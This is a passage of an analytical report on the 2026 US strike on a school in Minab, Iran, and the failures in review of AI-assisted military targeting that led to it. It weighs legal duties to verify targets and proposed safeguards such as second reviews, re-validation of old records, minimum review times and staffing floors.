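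After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies, but that doesn't prove it would have flagged the school. If it can search only systems connected to Maven, it could still miss a note like the one from 2019.

The Pentagon says it is still investigating the strike, and none of this is an official finding about the cause. The officials described a series of smaller failures, not one catastrophic decision. Their accounts so far don't establish whether the strike would have gone ahead if staff had trusted Maven less.

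### What the final approver could have seen

Investigators have not published the Minab target folder or named the person who approved the strike. But the way target folders work suggests how a conscientious approver could have missed the error. If the main record lists a building as a naval facility, a lawyer relying on it will find a clear military objective. The analyst who estimates civilian harm may assume the building holds sailors instead of pupils. A search of the no-strike list may find nothing because nobody has entered the building there as a school. The approver might then take the legal opinion, the low casualty estimate and the clean search for three separate confirmations, although all three depend on the same old classification.

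To find the error, the approver would have had to open a recent image or ask someone outside the process about the site. One officer can't do this for a thousand targets on the eve of a war. These checks belong earlier, when staff develop and validate targets, and they are quite feasible then. If 1 percent of the buildings on a list of 1,000 changed use each year (an invented rate), 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 percent, of the records would be wrong after nine years without an update, or 86 targets. An analyst taking 15 minutes to compare each record with a current image would need 250 hours for the whole list, so ten analysts working ten hours a day would finish in two and a half days. Some sites on a real list would need much longer than 15 minutes.

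The easiest chance to catch the error came in 2019, when one analyst had already done the work and the military only had to copy the result into the main database. The military failed to integrate that result, even though Maven combined more than 150 data inputs. Later, during target development, an imagery analyst should have compared the record with the site as it looked in 2026. The second look that doctrine recommends for targets validated long ago was another chance to catch the error.

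A civilian-harm team might also have found the school by mapping who lived and worked around the base. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. No team looked at the Minab site, partly because the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one and partly because leaders chose not to involve that team in planning. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

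The strike also suggests that targets hit on the first day of the war may not have received the most careful review, even though US forces worked from a long-standing list. According to the officials, the demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalizing those targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before this war much of that work took several minutes in Maven.

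There may have been one more chance to intervene during the attack. A caption published by Fox News puts two reported strikes on the school about 40 minutes apart, long enough for someone watching to see children and call off the second. But the munitions specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones told Reuters that the images suggested the school and the base were struck at or nearly at the same time. It is impossible to say whether that chance existed until the military publishes the launch and impact times.

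In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission's findings, as reported, do not identify who in the chain of review failed to verify the target.

### The inquiry and Congress

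The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A preliminary review in early March reached the same conclusion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages on 19 June. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, although investigators in the main inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), by the Russian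 state outlet Sputnik, also relied on CNN and said the final phase had waited for months. President Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

By September, officials said that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic.

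Members of Congress have repeatedly asked about civilian casualties in Iran. Admiral Cooper told members in May that he was committed to transparency. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings of the school strike investigation within a week, as Reuters' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026) reported. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic members of both chambers asked Hegseth to explain civilian casualties in Iran, according to the Croatian outlet 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*. Thomas Massie, a Republican like the president, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles linked the school strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection and his removal of the most senior military lawyers.

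Two draft defense bills would go further than letters. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by saying that the investigation is still open, and the report would not necessarily become public. The Senate version would seek to compel the release of the Minab report and of other investigations into civilian harm. In October, negotiators were still working on a common text.

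Members of Congress also have trouble seeing the command's work for themselves. In a 3 March memo, Hegseth ordered that congressional visits to Central Command's region receive no support without his personal approval. The Pentagon later refused requests from Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, to visit bases there. Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stopped giving press conferences after early May. Until then, the Pentagon had reported on the war mostly in totals of targets struck.

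Those totals and Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions are most of what the military has officially disclosed about review during the war. It has not said how many people approved targets, how long they spent on each or how many they rejected. For Minab, it has not disclosed who held engagement authority, whether a lawyer looked at the site, or what the folder contained. It also hasn't said how many other targets struck on the first day were based on records as old as the school's.

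## Rules and working methods meant to keep review real

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to take precautions to limit harm to civilians. The treaty has 174 member states. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the verification rule is probably also customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty.

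The United States is not a member but accepts a duty to verify. The July 2023 update to the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guidance for US forces, requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, doubts that the update changes how much evidence a strike needs, since the 2016 edition already ruled out attacks based on speculation. The Pentagon also said that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. A separate directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it doesn't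 specify how carefully a person must review advice from software.

### Whether a small staff makes less review "feasible"

The manual defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that Britain used the same words when it ratified the protocol. Whether a judgment about a target is reasonable depends partly on "the time and resources reasonably available", the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

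If a commander assigns 20 people to review 1,000 nominations an hour, each nomination gets 72 seconds of one person's time. On a permissive reading, the law requires only that reviewers use those seconds in good faith, because a ten-minute check wasn't practically possible. This reading has some support. Voss writes that "feasible" sets a standard of diligence and doesn't require everything possible. Wolf accepts that states may consider military drawbacks, including that longer reviews mean either fewer targets or more reviewers.

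Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a party's "deliberate compression of the time available to verify targets" cannot excuse failing to take precautions. On this reading, the commander is responsible for the earlier decision that set the pace and the staffing. Wolf quotes an older source in support of this view, the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information on targets. That duty would mean little if a commander could avoid it by making the system too small.

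Wolf offers a test that helps decide between the two. A precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. If 20 percent of nominations are wrong, a check that halves the errors prevents ten wrong nominations in every 100. If 1 percent are wrong, the same check prevents one wrong nomination in every 200, and a commander could more easily decide that the delay isn't worth it.

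Checking a nominated target is at least as useful when nominations arrive faster. The checks delay other targets only if the staff doesn't grow. Delay could be disastrous if the target is a launcher about to fire, but it probably matters very little for the 800th warehouse on a list. A shortage of reviewers can therefore limit what is feasible in an emergency, but it is a poor excuse for a commander who had weeks to find more people or could have left the warehouse until the next day.

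There is also a limit that applies regardless of the military burden. Wolf writes that if a method picks out civilians extremely often and the reviewers don't correct it, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. A commander who hasn't measured the error rate can't tell how close the cell is to that limit. Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution to consider.

Voss mentions a fear that decision-makers will exploit the vagueness of "good faith" because nobody can really enforce it in court. Working methods can be more specific than the law about what a reviewer must do.

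### Checks on the target

A second reviewer judges the nomination without seeing the first reviewer's answer and, ideally, uses a different source. This mainly supplies independent information, one of the four conditions for a real review. It also makes refusal easier, since no one has to object alone. At two minutes each, second reviews of 1,000 nominations add about 33 hours of labor but little delay if both reviewers work at the same time. The method fails when both reviewers rely on the same record.

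Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed a version of this in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), their bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it becomes law. But a non-AI source can also be wrong. The outdated database entry for the school at Minab came from human intelligence work, so it might have satisfied the rule if read literally.

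Wolf suggests, more precisely, that reviewers check targets against a feature the software hasn't already used. How well this works depends on the feature. Checking that Lavender's targets were male fit his description but, by the officers' accounts, caught few errors. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE defends Israeli practice partly on the grounds that legal advisers verify the facts as well as the law.

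Another method is to show reviewers the evidence before the recommendation. They see an image without a box or label and record what is in it before seeing the software's answer. This protects their independent judgment and exposes any lack of competence. It may add only seconds when the image is clear. But reviewers soon realize that the software sends only images in which it has found something. Mixing in an equal number of images that the software didn't mark would fix this, but would double the work.

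The method works better for a truck in a photograph than for a person whom software has scored on years of phone data. Wolf thinks a human is unlikely to be able to retrace such a calculation in the time available. That leaves a "plausibility test", in which the reviewer looks at some of the data and asks whether the result seems right. The test's value depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the system is to understand. A report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise identifies uncertainties, assumptions and biases not only in the tool but also in its user and in how the two interact.

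Old target records need to be re-validated. Voss notes that the Pentagon's examples of feasible precautions already include "reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals" and when new information arrives. A headquarters could give every record an expiry date and have the software block a strike until an analyst has compared the record with a recent image. This check supplies current, independent information, and most of the work is done before a war. Checking 5,000 targets once a year, at 15 minutes each, takes 1,250 hours, or about two-thirds of one analyst's working year. Quarterly checks would need about three analysts.

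A hurried analyst could renew the date without looking, and even one who looks could miss a change in a building's use, because its appearance can stay the same. At Minab an analyst had noticed the change, but the correction never reached the main database, so whoever does the check must also be able to correct the record.

When the target is a person, a recheck has to establish both that the person on the list is a fighter and that the person found at an address is the one on the list. Wolf finds that NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine and its US counterpart cover both checks in principle but don't distinguish between them, probably because soldiers who meet a target face to face normally need only one.

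### Checks on the reviewer

A headquarters could set a minimum review time for each type of target, perhaps one minute for a launcher in open desert and 15 for a building in a town. The software would keep the approval button inactive until the time had passed. Sixty town buildings would then take at least 15 hours of reviewers' time. But an officer could still spend the 15 minutes on email. Officers might also come to treat the minimum as enough for every case. Jessica Dorsey describes a similar danger in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a note for the Dutch think tank HCSS. She writes that numbers such as a cutoff for expected civilian deaths can overshadow humanitarian concerns, and that fast software operating at large scale could make this worse.

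Wolf lists review time among the working conditions that can reduce automation bias, citing a report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, among other sources. He doesn't specify how much time is needed, and the requirements described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) don't include a minimum either.

Instructors can plant errors to test whether reviewers use their time well. In training, they mix wrong nominations with right ones and count how many of each the reviewers approve. The number of wrong nominations approved lets them calculate what Wolf calls the "detection rate", the share of the software's errors that the human catches. The exercise builds and tests competence, and if instructors vary the pace, it can also test whether reviewers have enough time.

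Testing reviewers with planted errors during training places no burden on operations, but realistic tests are long. At 45 seconds per nomination, a reviewer needs two and a half hours to see 20 errors if 10 percent of nominations are wrong, and 25 hours if 1 percent are. Instructors will be tempted to plant more errors than the real system makes, which keeps trainees unusually alert, so they perform better in the test than they would in a war. Planting obvious errors also inflates their results.

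The Pentagon's manual mentions training, education and red-teaming, in which people deliberately challenge a plan or assessment, as ways to reduce cognitive bias, but presents them as going beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees, arguing that if commanders know that bias leads to misidentified targets and that training reduces it, the training is itself a feasible precaution. Voss reaches a similar conclusion from the duty of good faith, which she doubts a commander can meet while knowingly doing nothing about such bias. She also suggests a response that takes little effort, treating a "high confidence" assessment as only moderately certain when bias often affects that kind of information.

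Logging the time spent, sources opened and reasons given for each decision would let auditors find reviewers who never have enough time, or a unit where nobody ever refuses. Reviewers should have to write a reason for approvals as well as refusals, so that refusing isn't more work. Writing one takes perhaps half a minute. However, superiors could use the same logs to rank officers by speed, and a record that a file was opened doesn't prove that anyone read it.

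The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require the military to keep records of target selection "data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association. Such records could show why the software nominated a building without showing whether the reviewer thought about the nomination. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository counted wrong nominations that a reviewer stopped, it could become the first regular source of data on whether review works.

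At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether auditors could examine a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A log of what human reviewers did would be easier to keep, and the military could start one without waiting for more explainable models.

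### Staffing floors and drills by hand

A staffing floor sets the smallest number of reviewers who must be on duty. A fixed number would soon be out of date, so the floor should rise with the workload:

reviewers on duty = nominations per hour × minutes per review × reviews per nomination ÷ 60

If a cell handles 100 nominations an hour and each gets two six-minute reviews, the floor is 20 reviewers. That would occupy everyone in a 20-person cell, even though 100 an hour is a tenth of the pace army leaders want. A cell with fewer reviewers must send fewer nominations forward. The floor protects reviewers' time, and it protects competence if it requires lawyers and trained analysts rather than just a number of people.

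It also cancels some of the staff savings, so officials may ignore it. A legal duty to keep an office open evidently doesn't guarantee that it will have the staff to do its work. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but in a report released in May 2026 on the Pentagon's wider civilian-harm program, its inspector general found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times.

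Drills without the software help targeteers stay competent and slow the loss of their ability to work manually when the software is unavailable. For a few hours, the cell handles nominations by hand, then compares its decisions with those it made using the software. The drills take up training time, and the cell learns little from them if the organizers choose a quiet day with a dozen easy targets.

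The Senate draft would require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that an earlier memo on the bill behind the draft called for human oversight and manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". An override is useful only if people can still do the work. A reliability threshold could also end the requirement just when errors have become rare and reviewers are out of practice at spotting them.

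### What Congress may make binding

The Senate draft, which the committee finished on 10 June 2026, largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who want faster adoption as well as tighter rules. The first purpose stated in the title of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) is a policy on "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems". In their summary, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the senators warn that China and Russia are moving quickly and add that "speed must be matched with care". Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

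It is unclear how far these rules would apply to software like MSS, which recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. Requiring a human decision changes little if a person already makes one. The official title of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, mentions only autonomous weapon systems. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the House bill on non-AI sources also stress machines that could kill on their own, although the bill's verification rule would apply to AI-generated targets. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators and militaries to look beyond autonomous weapons.

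None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its defense bill, which includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January.

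### When slower review costs lives

Commanders have a serious objection to all these measures. A launcher that escapes during a second review may kill the soldiers or civilians it was aimed at, and nobody will record those deaths as the result of a safeguard. Stricter standards of evidence also exclude real targets. In an example from Wolf, a system that nominates only people who match every feature of a militant is wrong once in 100 nominations but misses half the real militants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that software doesn't need sleep and that the older, larger staffs missed opportunities too.

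How much a delay costs depends mainly on how long the target stays. Suppose a cell is ready to strike 100 supposed launchers, of which ten are really something else. A second review takes five minutes, catches six of the ten mistakes and wrongly refuses none of the real launchers. If launchers leave at random at a steady rate, the delay has these effects:

| Average time before a launcher leaves | Real launchers that escape during the review, of 90 | Wrong strikes prevented |
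|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 6 |

A commander could reasonably refuse the second review in the first row, especially if the launchers threaten a city, but refusing it in the last row would be very hard to justify. Buildings don't move, although the people and equipment inside may leave. The choice also depends on what is near each object, since a strike on an empty truck in a desert does less harm than one on a bus.

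The law already allows for differences in urgency. Boothby agrees with the Pentagon that soldiers under fire may be able to take few precautions, while planners of a future attack may need to gather more information before they approve it. The House bill exempts missile defense, where seconds matter. A headquarters could likewise use a faster review for targets that pose an immediate threat and apply the full checks to everything else. Adding reviewers would also shorten the wait, but it would reduce the staff savings.

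Careful review also has military value. A force that fires a missile at a drilling rig it mistook for a launcher has one fewer missile to use against the real launcher, which is still there. The Pentagon says verification reduces uncertainty and makes operations more effective, and Boothby agrees.

A cell under pressure will be tempted to call every target urgent so it can use the fast lane. The headquarters would have to log the reason for each use and check later whether the target had really been about to move or fire. If half of a day's "urgent" targets turn out to be warehouses, the fast lane has become a way to avoid review.
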